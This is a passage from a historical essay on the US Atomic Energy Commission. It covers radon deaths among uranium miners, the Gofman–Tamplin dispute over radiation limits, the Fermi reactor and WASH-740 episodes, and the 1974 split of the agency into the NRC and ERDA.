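| 1959 | First apparent excess; an AEC commissioner later recalled four deaths | Copple |
| 1960 | At least 4.5 times the expected number among white miners | ACHRE |
| 1990 | 410 deaths among 4,100 miners, with about 75 expected | ACHRE |

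The figure for 1960 covered only white miners because the Service had no comparable rates for the Navajo. By 1990 lung cancer had killed 410 miners, one in ten of the whole group. Radon may not account for all 335 extra deaths, since most of the miners smoked. In 1994 a government analysis of eleven studies from around the world attributed, on average, more than half of the lung cancers among the white Colorado Plateau miners to radon. If the same share applied to the whole group, radon caused more than 205 of the 410 deaths.

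The 1994 analysis also found that the risk rose roughly in proportion to exposure. In a mine at five times the working level, bringing the air down to that level would therefore have prevented about four-fifths of the cancers that radon caused.

### The 1967 limit

In January 1956 Roy Albert of the Division of Biology and Medicine told an AEC advisory committee that the tentative decision was to "sit tight" and see what the states did. He acknowledged some discontent about this, because the AEC controlled how much uranium the industry could produce and what it was paid. Eisenbud replied that if the price didn't cover ventilation, the AEC should change the price.

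After the excess of cancers appeared in 1959, the AEC's general manager suggested that federal departments meet to consider what to do. Their committee opposed new federal legislation and recommended pressing the states to do more. New Mexico had begun enforcing its limit in 1958, and Colorado and Utah followed in the 1960s. Arizona's inspector took measurements but had no power to set a limit.

In 1960 a Colorado mining official reportedly said that 98 percent of the mines would have to stop work if they had to meet the working level. This is the best evidence that a strict rule would have interrupted the uranium supply. But the estimate applied to a rule that took effect immediately, after operators had put off the needed work for a decade. With a few years' notice and a uranium price that covered the cost of fans, most mines could probably have kept operating.

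The Labor Department was not using its power under the Public Contracts Act of 1936 to set safety rules for work done under federal contracts. It believed the act covered mines controlled by the mills but not independent mines. By 1962 it was considering radiation rules but waiting for the Federal Radiation Council to recommend a limit. In 1967 Labor Secretary Willard Wirtz announced a limit of 0.3 working levels, the first the federal government could enforce in mines supplying it with uranium. He told Congress that seventeen years of debate over who was responsible had produced no adequate standards. That July the President approved a separate proposal from the Council.

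At the Joint Committee's hearings that year, members and witnesses argued over the right limit, and some worried that Wirtz's was impractical. Chet Holifield, now chairman, asked AEC commissioner James Ramey whether it might have been sounder to put the agency in charge of radiation in the mines from the beginning. Ramey answered that this was easier to see in hindsight. He conceded that the AEC could have shown more leadership on "whether or not we had the authority", and could have moved faster in the mid-1960s, when fallout had taken priority. Ramey treated the question of authority as more open than the AEC's lawyers had.

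Holifield then offered him the excuse that the AEC and the committee had still been accumulating knowledge. This was fair about the American death rates, but officials had understood the radon levels and the value of ventilation since 1951.

### *Begay v. United States*

The lawsuit eventually had 205 plaintiffs, all Navajo, and Copple tried the claims of eleven miners or their survivors. In July 1984 he found "no doubt" that radon daughters had caused the miners' lung and respiratory cancers, but he did not find the same for one man's bladder cancer. He dismissed the claims anyway under the discretionary-function exception, which protected the decisions to leave mine safety to the states, to wait for an agreed limit, and not to warn the miners.

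Two months earlier, Jenkins had ruled for some of the people downwind of the Nevada tests, so Copple had to explain why the miners should lose. He reasoned that the staff in Nevada had disobeyed instructions to warn people, whereas the Public Health Service had carried out its plan exactly. On this reasoning, the government was less exposed to liability for deciding not to warn the miners than it would have been for planning to warn them and failing to do so. An appeals court agreed in 1985 that the exception covered both the lack of standards and the lack of warnings, according to ELR's *Begay v. United States* (1985).

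Copple thought officials had weighed the miners' safety against an urgent need for uranium. ACHRE found no evidence that they had relied on national security as a reason for not ventilating the mines, and Holaday testified that nobody had ever told him to hold back for that reason. But if Copple was right about the agreement with the mine owners, the need for uranium did influence the decision not to warn the miners. Copple wrote that the tragedy "cries for redress" and left the remedy to Congress, which created a compensation program in 1990.

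### Avoiding a safety mandate

The AEC's interest in production helps to explain Warren's attempt to censor Hueper, but it doesn't explain the disagreement inside the agency over health rules. The New York office wanted the rules even though it bought the uranium, while the Division of Biology and Medicine, which didn't buy any, opposed them, the reverse of what a simple conflict-of-interest theory would predict.

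Agencies without a production mission did little better. The Public Health Service kept its bargain with the mine owners. The Interior Department was responsible for enforcing safety in mines on the Navajo reservation, so it could not claim that this was a state's job, and it twice closed mines there because of dust. But it decided not to act on radon until the government had an enforceable limit, and the Labor Department was also waiting for one. With so many agencies involved, each could leave it to another to act first.

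In this case the AEC looks more like a production agency avoiding a safety mandate than one struggling to combine two mandates. Giving its safety work to a separate body in 1949 would not have led to ventilation in any mine unless Congress had also given that body the power to set and enforce a limit.

The leased mines suggest that a dual mandate might even have helped. The AEC wanted the ore from these mines and also accepted responsibility for the air in them, and conditions improved within a year. But by then miners had begun to die and the Joint Committee was following the AEC's progress, so the agency might not have been as diligent in 1949.

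## The dispute with Gofman and Tamplin

The AEC had argued that radiation in the uranium mines was someone else's responsibility, but it set up a large program to study the hazards of its own work at Livermore, its weapons laboratory in California. John Gofman, a physician and chemist at the University of California, ran the program from 1963. By late 1969 he and his colleague Arthur Tamplin were telling Congress that the government's radiation limit would permit thousands of cancer deaths a year. Within about three years both men had lost their research programs.

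### A biomedical division for a weapons laboratory

The contaminated milk of 1962 prompted the program. John Foster, Livermore's director, told Gofman that some commissioners wanted biomedical advice at the laboratory so that another scandal like the one in Utah would not catch them "flatfooted". Gofman recalled the conversation three decades later in the Department of Energy's *Oral History of Dr. John W. Gofman, M.D., Ph.D.* (1995). John Totter, who directed the AEC's Division of Biology and Medicine from 1967 to 1972, gave a similar reason in the department's *Oral History of Biochemist John Randolph Totter, Ph.D.* (1995), saying that his predecessor, Charles Dunham, had hoped for "some control over the iodine problem". Dunham may have meant the contamination or the argument about it.

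Dunham did not want Gofman. According to Totter, one of the National Institutes of Health had ended a grant to Gofman for what it considered bad science, though Totter was not sure the institute had been right. Foster refused to take the program unless Gofman ran it, and Dunham gave in. They settled the matter over a summer when the AEC's advisory committee on biology was not meeting, so its members learned of the decision too late to object.

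In 1957 Gofman had said publicly that nobody had proved any harm from test fallout, a position he later regretted. But by 1962 he distrusted the AEC, and Foster had to persuade him. Foster promised his full backing and offered to get a letter from the university guaranteeing that Gofman could return to his professorship whenever he liked. When they signed the papers in Washington, Gofman warned Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman and his own former doctoral supervisor, that he would not let secrecy keep the public from learning what it ought to know. Seaborg answered, "Jack, all we want is the truth."

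These assurances covered Gofman's salary and his freedom to speak. They did not cover his research budget, which still came from the AEC.

The agency soon tested Gofman's independence. Within three months, Gofman recalled, Dunham asked him and the rest of the committee reviewing Harold Knapp's iodine paper to talk Knapp out of publishing it, and they declined. If Gofman remembered correctly, Dunham tried to suppress the paper and failed. In about 1965 Gofman told Livermore's directors that a plan to dig a new Panama canal with 300 hydrogen bombs was "biological insanity". He heard some grumbling afterwards but kept his program.

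### Tamplin's 4,000 deaths

In September 1969 *Esquire* published an article on infant deaths by Ernest Sternglass, a physicist at the University of Pittsburgh. The American infant death rate had fallen steadily for decades but hardly changed in the 1950s and early 1960s, and Sternglass blamed fallout. The Nation's *Remembering Ernest Sternglass* puts his estimate at roughly 375,000 excess deaths, while Calabrese's *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy* (2023) puts it at about 400,000, plus two million fetal deaths.

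Sternglass compared the actual infant death rate with the rate he would have expected if the earlier decline had continued. The gap could have had many causes. Infant mortality cannot keep falling at the same pace forever, and doctors may already have prevented the deaths that were easiest to prevent.

The AEC sent Sternglass's work to Livermore, where Gofman gave it to Tamplin. Tamplin rejected the claim but estimated that fallout might have killed up to about 4,000 infants, a hundredth of Sternglass's number. Colleagues at Livermore treated him as a hero for discrediting Sternglass, but officials in Washington were unhappy.

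Accounts differ on what the AEC officials wanted. Gofman said that Totter and Spofford English, another senior AEC official, objected only to publication in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which the public could read, and preferred a genetics journal. He accused them of wanting a "whitewash" and told them to go to hell. The Nation's *John Gofman's Nuclear Courage* reports that AEC officials asked for a critique without an estimate. Both accounts could be true if the officials wanted the critique in the magazine and the estimate in the journal.

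Asking Tamplin to show his rough estimate to specialists first would have been fairly mild pressure, but asking him to leave it out would have been attempted suppression, because the estimated 4,000 deaths were the part of his work that reflected badly on the tests. Without the estimate, the public would have learned that an AEC scientist had refuted Sternglass, but not that he thought thousands of infants might have died. Tamplin published it in the *Bulletin* anyway.

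### Cancer deaths at 170 millirem

The larger dispute began with a reactor planned for Monticello, Minnesota, about 35 miles from Minneapolis. In 1968 Dean Abrahamson, a professor at the University of Minnesota, asked a friend in Tamplin's group to help judge its risks. Gofman and Tamplin at first thought reactors released too little radiation to worry about. Tamplin changed his mind and then persuaded Gofman.

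Gofman and Tamplin started from the federal guide for the whole population, an average of 0.17 rem (170 millirem) a year. The figure came from geneticists at the National Academy of Sciences, who in 1956 had allowed each person 5 rem from nonmedical sources over a thirty-year generation. The geneticists had been concerned with inherited damage and had not estimated cancers. Gofman and Tamplin asked how many cancers the same dose would cause.

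Gofman presented their answer to a meeting of engineers in San Francisco on 29 October 1969. As Calabrese reconstructs it, the calculation ran as follows:

- Each rem raises a person's yearly risk of cancer by 1 percent of its normal level, so 100 rem would double it.
- Someone who receives 0.17 rem a year from birth has accumulated about 5 rem by the age of thirty, and therefore has a 5 percent higher risk.
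- The normal rate is about 280 cancers a year per 100,000 people, and 5 percent of that is 14. Among 100 million Americans over thirty, this means 14,000 extra cancers a year.
- Children are more sensitive to radiation, so another 2,000 should be added for younger people, making 16,000.

Gofman and Tamplin soon decided that 50 rem might be enough to double the risk, which raised the total to 32,000. Calabrese describes these as cancers, but Gofman spoke of deaths, and the numbers fit deaths well. Cancer and leukemia killed about 320,000 Americans a year around 1970, and 5 percent of that is 16,000.

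The calculation depended heavily on the linear model. Gofman acknowledged that the firm evidence about people came from doses of around 100 rads. He and Tamplin extended a straight line from there to a dose twenty times smaller, which people would receive slowly over thirty years.

Some scientists outside the AEC thought the result far too high. Marvin Schneiderman, a statistician at the National Cancer Institute, said it was ten times too high even if one accepted all of Gofman's assumptions. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg called the cancer estimate "highly implausible", although he too wanted stricter limits because of the risk of mutations.

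Calabrese also argues that Gofman and Tamplin misused the idea of a doubling dose, which geneticists had defined by its effect over many generations. That objection is weak, because a dose that doubles a group's cancer rate is a clear enough idea whatever geneticists meant by the term. The real question was how large the dose was. He also suspects that they adjusted their assumptions to reach 32,000, but he infers this from the arithmetic. Calabrese is a prominent opponent of the linear model and, according to *Nuclear Power Reforms*, strongly supports President Trump's recent orders to rewrite American radiation rules, so his judgments of Gofman's motives should be treated with some caution.

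### What a limit permits

The AEC replied that nobody would receive close to 170 millirem from nuclear power. Gofman recalled that in television debates its officials said the public would never get even one millirem. In *Response to Gofman and Tamplin*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1970, the agency rejected the claim that the standards were inadequate.

On the linear model, the estimated deaths shrink in proportion to the dose:

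| Assumption about risk | Deaths a year at 170 millirem | Deaths a year at 1 millirem |
|---|---|---|
| Gofman and Tamplin's higher estimate | 32,000 | About 190 |
| Their lower estimate | 16,000 | About 95 |
| One-tenth of the lower estimate | 1,600 | About 9 |
| No harm at doses this small | 0 | 0 |

If the AEC was right about actual exposures, anyone who took 32,000 deaths as a forecast was badly misled. But Gofman and Tamplin were asking how much exposure the government would allow. They replied that if the public would never receive even one millirem, the AEC could cut the limit to 17 millirem without losing anything. By Gofman's account, officials then said they did not know whether 17 would leave "enough of a cushion".

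There can be good reasons to keep the limit above actual exposures, since equipment fails and a growing industry might need room for many plants. But an agency that wants to allow more radiation has to justify the harm the extra radiation would do. It was unfair for the AEC to cite the low exposures when it discussed the danger while also seeking to keep the high limit for the industry's needs.

The limit did not look harmless on more conventional estimates of risk either. Gofman later told Mother Earth News that he and Tamplin had found a risk twenty times as high as the official estimates. Taken literally, that ratio means the official estimates implied 1,600 deaths a year if everyone received the permitted average dose.

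Many scientists disliked the way Gofman and Tamplin made their case. In May 1970 an editorial in Physics Today used them as an example of scientists who had been "less than fully responsible" in public. The physicist Freeman Dyson wrote to the magazine to defend their reasoning, arguing that anyone setting a safety standard should assume the linear model until there is good evidence against it. His argument justifies a cautious limit even if the true number of deaths is probably lower than the model predicts, but it does not justify telling people that the predicted number will die.

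The AEC's supporters made worse mistakes in the other direction. Chet Holifield of the Joint Committee summoned Gofman and Tamplin to his office and said the commissioners had told him that a hundred times the permitted dose would hurt nobody. That dose would be 17 rem a year, or 510 rem by the age of thirty, about five times the dose at which scientists already had firm evidence of cancer in people. So the claim was hard to defend even without the linear model.

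Gofman and Tamplin thought the idea of a safe radiation dose came from Robley Evans of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had reported no harm below 1,000 rads among the radium dial painters. *Studies of Radium-Exposed Humans* (Gofman and Tamplin, 1969), a supplement to their Senate testimony, attacked the use of such evidence. Even if Evans was right about the painters, his results could not show that the same dose would be safe for the breast, lung or thyroid, because radium mainly irradiates bone.

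### The AEC's retreat and the Academy's review

Gofman and Tamplin had taken their case to a Senate subcommittee under Edmund Muskie on 18 November 1969, asking for a limit at least ten times lower. The hearing attracted national publicity, and on 1 December Muskie wrote to Robert Finch, the secretary of health, education, and welfare, who also chaired the Federal Radiation Council. In January 1970 Finch recommended that the Council review the past decade's evidence and produce numerical estimates of the risk from low doses. In February Surgeon General Steinfeld (1970) asked for the work to begin. The Council turned to the National Academy of Sciences.

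The Academy's committee was not obviously on Gofman's side. Its chairman, Cyril Comar, had served with Gofman on the committee that reviewed Knapp's paper. Before the study began, Comar wrote to Dunham, who had moved from the AEC to the Academy. He said that no evidence supported Gofman and Tamplin's position and that the leading radiation bodies disagreed with them, but that public concern had "forced the committee to take up the issue". But several members already favored the linear model, including E. B. Lewis, whose estimate of leukemia risk the AEC's staff had used against the Utah study in 1965.

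In 1971, before the committee reported, the AEC proposed design objectives for reactors that were much lower than the existing limit. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission*, a chapter of the book *Advice and Dissent*, says the AEC had "retreated". A design objective is a level of release that engineers must plan for in normal operation. It does not mark the boundary between safe and unsafe doses, so the AEC could adopt one without admitting that 170 millirem was too high.

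The AEC also had a practical reason to retreat. Local groups opposing new reactors had not found a respectable technical basis for their fear of a catastrophic accident, so in licensing hearings they argued about routine releases instead, and Gofman and Tamplin testified about them. Lower releases would weaken that argument. The new objectives should also have been fairly easy to meet if reactors exposed the public to as little radiation as the AEC said, which makes the AEC's resistance in 1969 harder to justify.

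In its 1972 report, the Academy's committee endorsed the linear model for cancer and recommended it to the Environmental Protection Agency, which had replaced the Federal Radiation Council. The model was the scientific assumption that mattered most to Gofman and Tamplin's case, and Tamplin was delighted by the endorsement. It also meant that the government could no longer dismiss a small average dose simply because nobody had observed cancers at that level.

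Accepting that risk rose in a straight line with dose did not settle how large the risk per rem was. About ten years after Gofman and Tamplin made their estimate, the Academy's experts and other advisory bodies put the risk at roughly a tenth of the pair's figure of 1 percent per rem. That would reduce 16,000 deaths a year to 1,600. The critics who had called the estimate too high were probably right, but a limit that could permit 1,600 deaths a year still needed a justification.

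### Talks, staff and money

After Gofman's talk in San Francisco, Michael May, who had succeeded Foster as Livermore's director, told him that the AEC was upset because reporters had called about a paper its officials had not seen. May asked for advance copies of future talks. Gofman agreed after May assured him that nobody would tolerate censorship.

The next talk was Tamplin's, on 28 December 1969, at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). Roger Batzel, May's deputy, crossed out so much of it that, according to Gofman, only the prepositions and conjunctions remained. Tamplin could give the original version only as a private citizen, paying for his own travel and doing without the laboratory's secretaries. Gofman told the organizers that Livermore was censoring its scientists and called it a "scientific whorehouse". Calabrese writes that the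 laboratory then backed down and paid for the trip.

A laboratory can reasonably check what its staff say in its name, and Batzel may have thought the paper was wrong. But assessing this hazard was Tamplin's job, and refusing to let him present his conclusions as a Livermore scientist would have hidden from the audience that the warning came from inside the AEC's program.

The Nation reports that in 1972 the AEC cut the funding for twelve of Tamplin's thirteen assistants, though Gofman remembered all thirteen being gone by then. Gofman's own research on chromosomes and cancer cost $250,000 a year. In 1972, he said, Batzel told him that the AEC had asked Livermore the year before to end the funding, and that the laboratory had refused because the work was good. Now, Batzel told him, the agency was threatening to take the same amount from Livermore's budget, which would put thirteen other people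 out of work. Gofman asked the National Cancer Institute for money, but it turned him down. He closed the program and went back to Berkeley.

The AEC had investigated an earlier charge of retaliation, at the Joint Committee's request. Two AEC officials visited Livermore and found no evidence of reprisal, according to minutes of the agency's Advisory Committee for Biology and Medicine. Muskie rejected their report as biased and turned to the president of the AAAS. His objection was reasonable, since the agency was investigating itself. The inquiry also came too early to cover the threat to Gofman's funding.

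Totter's recollections are more damaging to the AEC than anything Gofman said, because Totter ran the division that funded the program and had no wish to help Gofman. Totter told the Department of Energy he had informed Batzel that he did not want Tamplin doing "any responsible work" and would like to see Gofman replaced. He could not fire either man, because they worked for the University of California. "But Batzel slowly got rid of both of them," he said. Totter still kept their photographs on his wall to remind him whom not to trust. Gofman told the Department of Energy that when he asked Seaborg for an apology in 1994, Seaborg replied that he had "opted for lesser sanctions" than the other commissioners wanted.

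Totter gave scientific reasons. He said that the AEC's geneticists thought Gofman had claimed far more for his chromosome research than it had shown, and that the Livermore program duplicated work at other laboratories. An agency does not have to keep paying for research it considers poor. Gofman and Tamplin had also become campaigners. Gofman wanted a five-year halt to new reactors and compared licensing one to murder, and both men became involved in an unsuccessful lawsuit to end federal control over reactor emissions.

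These reasons help explain the AEC's decisions, but they do not refute the charge of retaliation. Totter complained about the pair's public claims as well as their research, and if Gofman reported Batzel accurately, the laboratory itself thought the chromosome work was worth paying for. The officials who controlled the money probably did have real doubts about the science, but they also wanted to be rid of two scientists who had embarrassed the agency.

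The estimate of 32,000 deaths reached Congress and national television, so the AEC did not suppress it. The pressure may have had more effect on people who had not yet spoken. While Gofman was preparing his testimony to the Joint Committee in January 1970, two Livermore scientists came separately to his office in the evening and told him that his calculations looked right. He asked each to help with part of the work, but both refused, saying that he had a professorship to protect him and they did not.

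## Reactor safety and the breakup of the agency

The dispute with Gofman and Tamplin was about the small amounts of radiation that reactors release in normal operation. A serious accident could release far more. The AEC had to judge that danger while urging power companies to build reactors. In 1956 and 1965, it tried to keep unwelcome expert findings from the public. Congress divided the agency in 1974, at least as much to find new sources of energy as to end its conflict of interest. The division separated promotion from safety regulation for civilian reactors, but the people who ran weapons work still oversaw the safety of that work themselves.

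### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, led by Walker Cisler of Detroit Edison, asked the AEC for permission to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, about thirty miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The company named it after the physicist Enrico Fermi. It was a fast breeder, a reactor that makes plutonium from the common form of uranium at least as fast as it uses its fuel. Liquid sodium, which can burn or explode if it touches air or water, would cool the reactor.

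Engineers had little experience with breeder reactors. In November 1955 part of the core of a small experimental breeder in Idaho had melted during a test. The AEC's scientists had known this might happen and had taken precautions, but the accident took only two seconds. Under some conditions the reactor's power had risen as the reactor grew hotter, when it should have fallen, and the experts had not clearly established why.

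The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts who reviewed reactors for the AEC, gave its opinion of the Fermi plan on 6 June 1956. Its members knew of no facts showing that the reactor would be unsafe at Lagoona Beach. But they found "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that it could run there without endangering the public, and they doubted that experiments would settle the matter by 1959 or 1960, when Cisler hoped to start the reactor. The most cautious members wanted a full-scale prototype built at a remote site first. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard professor who led the review of fast reactors, thought most of the known problems were solvable. He worried more about problems the designers had not anticipated, which in his experience arose with every new technology.

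On 28 June Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, told a House subcommittee that he intended to be at the groundbreaking on 8 August, although the commissioners had not yet decided whether to allow construction. The next day Thomas Murray, another commissioner, read the safeguards committee's conclusions into the subcommittee's record. He was asking for more research money, but he also went to Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee. Anderson later wrote that Murray feared the AEC would ignore the warning. Mazuzan and Walker think Murray's hostility to Strauss probably played a part too.

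Anderson asked for the whole letter. The AEC sent it but asked the Joint Committee to keep it confidential, and the committee sent it back. The AEC also refused to give it to the governor of Michigan. Officials argued that advisers would be less frank if their letters became public, and that this letter would mislead anyone who had not followed the discussions behind it. That is a fair argument for protecting drafts and early opinions, but a much weaker one for withholding a unanimous conclusion about the safety of people living near a reactor, particularly when the governor of their state was asking for it. The AEC's reasons had nothing to do with military secrecy or doubts about the experts' competence, so withholding the letter counts as suppression, although Murray had already made its main conclusion public.

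On 1 August the commissioners voted three to one, with Murray opposed, for a conditional permit that allowed Cisler's company to build the reactor but not to operate it until the company had resolved the safety problems. Commissioner Harold Vance acknowledged that the AEC would not ordinarily allow construction before it was satisfied about safety, but he thought waiting might delay an important program. Murray asked his colleagues to say in the press release that the vote had not been unanimous, and they refused.

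The decision was less reckless than Anderson and Chet Holifield made it sound. A reactor under construction has no fuel and cannot melt down, and the company had promised to do many of the experiments that the safeguards committee wanted. Rogers McCullough, the committee's chairman, told his members that he did not think the AEC had gone against their advice. Anderson and Holifield also had a political reason to attack the permit, since they wanted the government to build power reactors itself and had just lost a vote on the issue. But the company had already spent $8 million, and the more it spent on construction, the harder it would be for the AEC to refuse an operating license.

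Both men called for separating the AEC's regulatory work from its promotion of nuclear power. In 1957 Congress left both functions with the agency, but it required a more open licensing process and made the safeguards committee's reports public. Three labor unions challenged the Fermi permit, and the Supreme Court eventually upheld it.

The AEC did not rush the reactor into operation. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962), the company was then applying to run it at no more than one megawatt of heat, a tiny fraction of its intended power. After the reactor began producing electricity, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of sodium and some of the fuel melted, the kind of surprise Brooks had predicted. Nobody was hurt.

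### The WASH-740 update

Power companies were reluctant to build reactors unless the government shared the cost of a major accident. Before Congress agreed to this in 1957, the Joint Committee asked the AEC how bad an accident could be. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory produced an estimate, known by its AEC number, WASH-740. In their worst case, an accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Congress then provided for $560 million in insurance and government payments, or 8 percent of that damage. Victims would have to ask Congress for anything more.

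The law covered only reactors licensed by August 1967. At a 1964 hearing on clarifying the law, Holifield asked Commissioner James Ramey, almost in passing, to update the Brookhaven study before the AEC requested an extension. Ramey agreed. Clifford Beck, the deputy director of regulation, led a steering committee of AEC officials, and Kenneth Downes again directed the work at Brookhaven.

Some officials hoped for more comforting results, because engineers had learned a good deal about reactors since 1957. But reactors had also grown much larger and so contained more radioactive material.

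| | 1957 study | Work on the update, 1964–65 |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical power of the reactor | 100–200 megawatts | 1,000 megawatts |
| Deaths in the worst case | 3,400 | 45,000 |
| Property damage in the worst case | $7 billion | $17 billion |
| Chance of a major accident, per reactor per year | Between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, as an educated guess | At most one in 500 from operating experience; perhaps one in a billion in expert opinion |

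Downes assumed that the core would melt, the safety systems would fail, and a large hole would open in the containment building. Radioactive material could then spread over an area the size of Pennsylvania. AEC officials wanted him to allow for the new safety systems, but he considered their benefits unproven or too small to matter. The officials' complaint was partly reasonable, because a study that assumes every safeguard will fail gives a poor idea of an ordinary accident, but Downes's task was to find the upper limit. David Okrent, who represented the safeguards committee on Beck's group, complained that his colleagues seemed "unhappy with the catastrophic results" and were secretly hoping somebody else would supply optimistic probabilities.

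Nobody could supply them with much confidence. The Planning Research Corporation, a company that Beck had hired, had about 1,500 reactor-years of operating experience to work from. If the chance of a catastrophe were one in 500 per reactor-year, the probability of getting through 1,500 reactor-years without one would be

(1 − 1/500)^1500 ≈ 0.05.

Such good luck would happen only one time in twenty, so the company could be 95 percent certain that the true chance was no higher than one in 500. It thought the chance was really much smaller, but it could not show this from experience alone. In a country with 1,000 reactors, a chance of one in 500 would mean two catastrophes a year, while a chance of one in a billion would mean one every million years. The AEC could not tell from the available evidence which figure was closer to the truth.

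The AEC also faced a political dilemma. If it published the worst case, the coal industry and opponents of reactors would quote it. But if it assumed that the safety systems would work, the study would show so little damage outside the plant that Congress might wonder why reactor owners needed government protection. Commissioner John Palfrey told his colleagues in March 1965 that the AEC was treating the risk as small enough to impose on a large population but too large for the manufacturers and owners to accept. He thought withholding the study would make the agency look even worse.

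Beck had suggested publishing a short summary without the damage figures, followed some months later by a technical report. He then showed the drafts to the reactor safety committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association. Its members recommended a few bland phrases instead. On 18 June 1965 the AEC sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter, which Holifield had seen in draft and endorsed. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, wrote that a major accident had become even less likely but that its consequences could be "substantially more" than WASH-740 had indicated. He gave no figures and did not mention how much work Brookhaven had done.

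AEC officials then hid the drafts' existence. Ramey persuaded the editors of *Nucleonics*, a trade journal, not to publish anything about them. David Pesonen, who had led the opposition to a reactor in California, asked Palfrey for a copy. Palfrey had once argued for publication but now replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated." This was true only in that the drafts were unfinished. In an October article in *The Nation*, Pesonen accused the AEC of suppressing the study, and the agency repeated Palfrey's answer to people who asked about it.

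The coal industry might have pressed the matter, but that spring its representatives had made an unwritten agreement with the AEC. The coal representatives would stop attacking reactors over safety, and AEC officials would stop attacking coal plants over air pollution. The public therefore heard less about both hazards. Congress extended the law for ten years.

This was clearly suppression. Officials feared that the figures would slow the growth of nuclear power. They also had honest doubts about the numbers, but those doubts do not explain why they discussed the drafts with the industry and then denied to the public that a report existed. Beck, who worked for the AEC's regulators, went along with the decision. The Joint Committee could not act as a check because its chairman had approved the letter in advance.

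The AEC did not release the drafts until the 1970s. Earlier publication would have mattered more to people who lived near proposed sites than to engineers, who already knew that a larger reactor contains more radioactive material. It would have given the local groups opposing new reactors the technical evidence about accidents that they lacked in licensing hearings.

### Emergency cooling

Downes told the industry's reviewers that his results meant "complete reliance must be placed on engineered safeguards," not that the country should stop building reactors. One of the most important safeguards was the emergency core cooling system. After a reactor shuts down, its radioactive waste products continue to give off heat. If a large pipe breaks and the ordinary cooling water escapes, the emergency system has to get more water into the core before the fuel melts.

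In the early 1970s the AEC held long public hearings on its rules for emergency cooling systems. In small-scale tests in Idaho, much of the emergency water had escaped before it reached the simulated core. Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the AEC's reactor program, questioned the witnesses. Engineers from the AEC's own staff and laboratories, including several of the people who knew the subject best, contradicted the agency's position that its calculations were conservative enough. Their testimony did not show that the systems would fail, and a small test rig could behave differently from a real reactor.

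The AEC deserves some credit for holding hearings in which opponents could question its experts at length, and for tightening the rules afterwards. The hearings also showed how much its regulators depended on other parts of the agency. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), a report on the bill that broke up the AEC, explains that an office outside the regulatory division managed reactor safety research. Contractors did the work, mostly in AEC-owned laboratories. To test a calculation they doubted, regulators had to rely on the organization that was developing reactors.

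The committee called the regulatory division "weak and undernourished". The AEC was correcting this neglect, though from a very low starting point. The division's budget had grown sixfold in five years, from $9 million of the $239 million that the AEC spent on developing and regulating civilian reactors in 1969 to $54 million of $386 million in 1974. Over the same period, the number of plants running, under construction or planned had grown from 104 to 247.

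Some of the division's failings had little to do with promotion, and an agency that only regulated could have had them too. An internal AEC study found that its precautions against the theft of plutonium and other bomb materials from private companies were "entirely inadequate". One reason was that the regulators gave theft less attention than reactor accidents.

### The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974

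President Nixon's first plan for reorganizing energy programs would have left the AEC's conflict of interest in place. In 1971 he proposed a large Department of Natural Resources, which would have taken over policy and funding for the AEC's research but left the agency otherwise unchanged. Congress did not pass the plan. In June 1973 he proposed moving the AEC's development work into a new energy research agency and leaving licensing to a separate Nuclear Energy Commission.

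The Arab oil embargo began four months later, so it did not produce the idea of a split, but it did make Congress move faster. On 7 November Nixon asked Congress to consider the research agency and the nuclear regulator separately from his larger reorganization, so that arguments over the reorganization would not delay them. He said the research agency was urgently needed to make the country self-sufficient in energy. American oil imports had grown by a third in a year.

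The Senate committee named consolidating energy research as the bill's first purpose and better regulation of nuclear power as its second. It called the separation of regulation from promotion an "additional purpose", in response to growing criticism of the AEC. But in *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), a White House file of advice to President Ford, budget director Roy Ash listed the separation among the bill's three major purposes and called it "a reform long sought by many groups". Holifield, who had wanted to separate the functions after the Fermi permit, sponsored the House bill.

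The energy shortage probably explains why Congress acted when it did, while the conflict of interest explains more about how the senators designed the regulator. Under the administration's original bill, the AEC's existing commissioners would have moved to the new commission without going back to the Senate for confirmation, and a single director would have continued to run the regulatory staff. The Senate committee thought this would do little more than rename the AEC. It made several changes:

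- Every commissioner would need Senate confirmation, including those who had served on the AEC.
- Separate directors for reactor safety, the security of nuclear materials, and safety research would report straight to the commissioners.
- The regulator would have its own research managers, with guaranteed access to the government's laboratories.
- Companies' officers and employees could face penalties if they failed to report dangerous defects, and the public would hear about abnormal events within five days.
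- Citizens' groups could ask the regulator for technical studies to use in licensing cases.

The subcommittee approved the bill 5–0 in April 1974, and the full committee approved it 10–0 in May. The final Act changed some of these provisions but kept the three offices, including the one for research.

The AEC accepted its own abolition. Its chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, had testified in favor of considering the bill quickly, and the agency advised Ford to sign it. It had good reason to be content, because AEC programs would supply about nine-tenths of the money and most of the staff for the new Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA). Environmental groups feared that ERDA would simply be the AEC's promotional side under another name. The Senate committee responded by declaring that no energy technology should receive unwarranted priority and by reserving some money for nonnuclear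 research. Nuclear fission's share of federal energy research was already falling, from 61 percent in 1973 to 40 percent in the proposed budget for 1975, but spending on it was still rising, from $406 million to about $725 million.

Ford signed the Act on 11 October 1974, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle 2025), a history of the breakup by the official historians of the two successor agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and ERDA began work on 19 January 1975. ERDA became part of the new Department of Energy in October 1977. In the early 1980s both the department and the NRC survived attempts to dismantle them.

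When the AEC was split, about 6,320 of its employees went to ERDA and 1,970 to the NRC. Ash expected ERDA to have $4.2 billion to spend in its first year and the NRC about $140 million. The NRC's figure was roughly double what the AEC had spent on regulation in 1974, but much of the increase was for safety research that the AEC had been managing elsewhere. The Senate committee expected the two new agencies together to cost only about $4 million a year more than the old arrangement.

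| Activity | Who ran it from 1975 | Who judged its safety |
|---|---|---|
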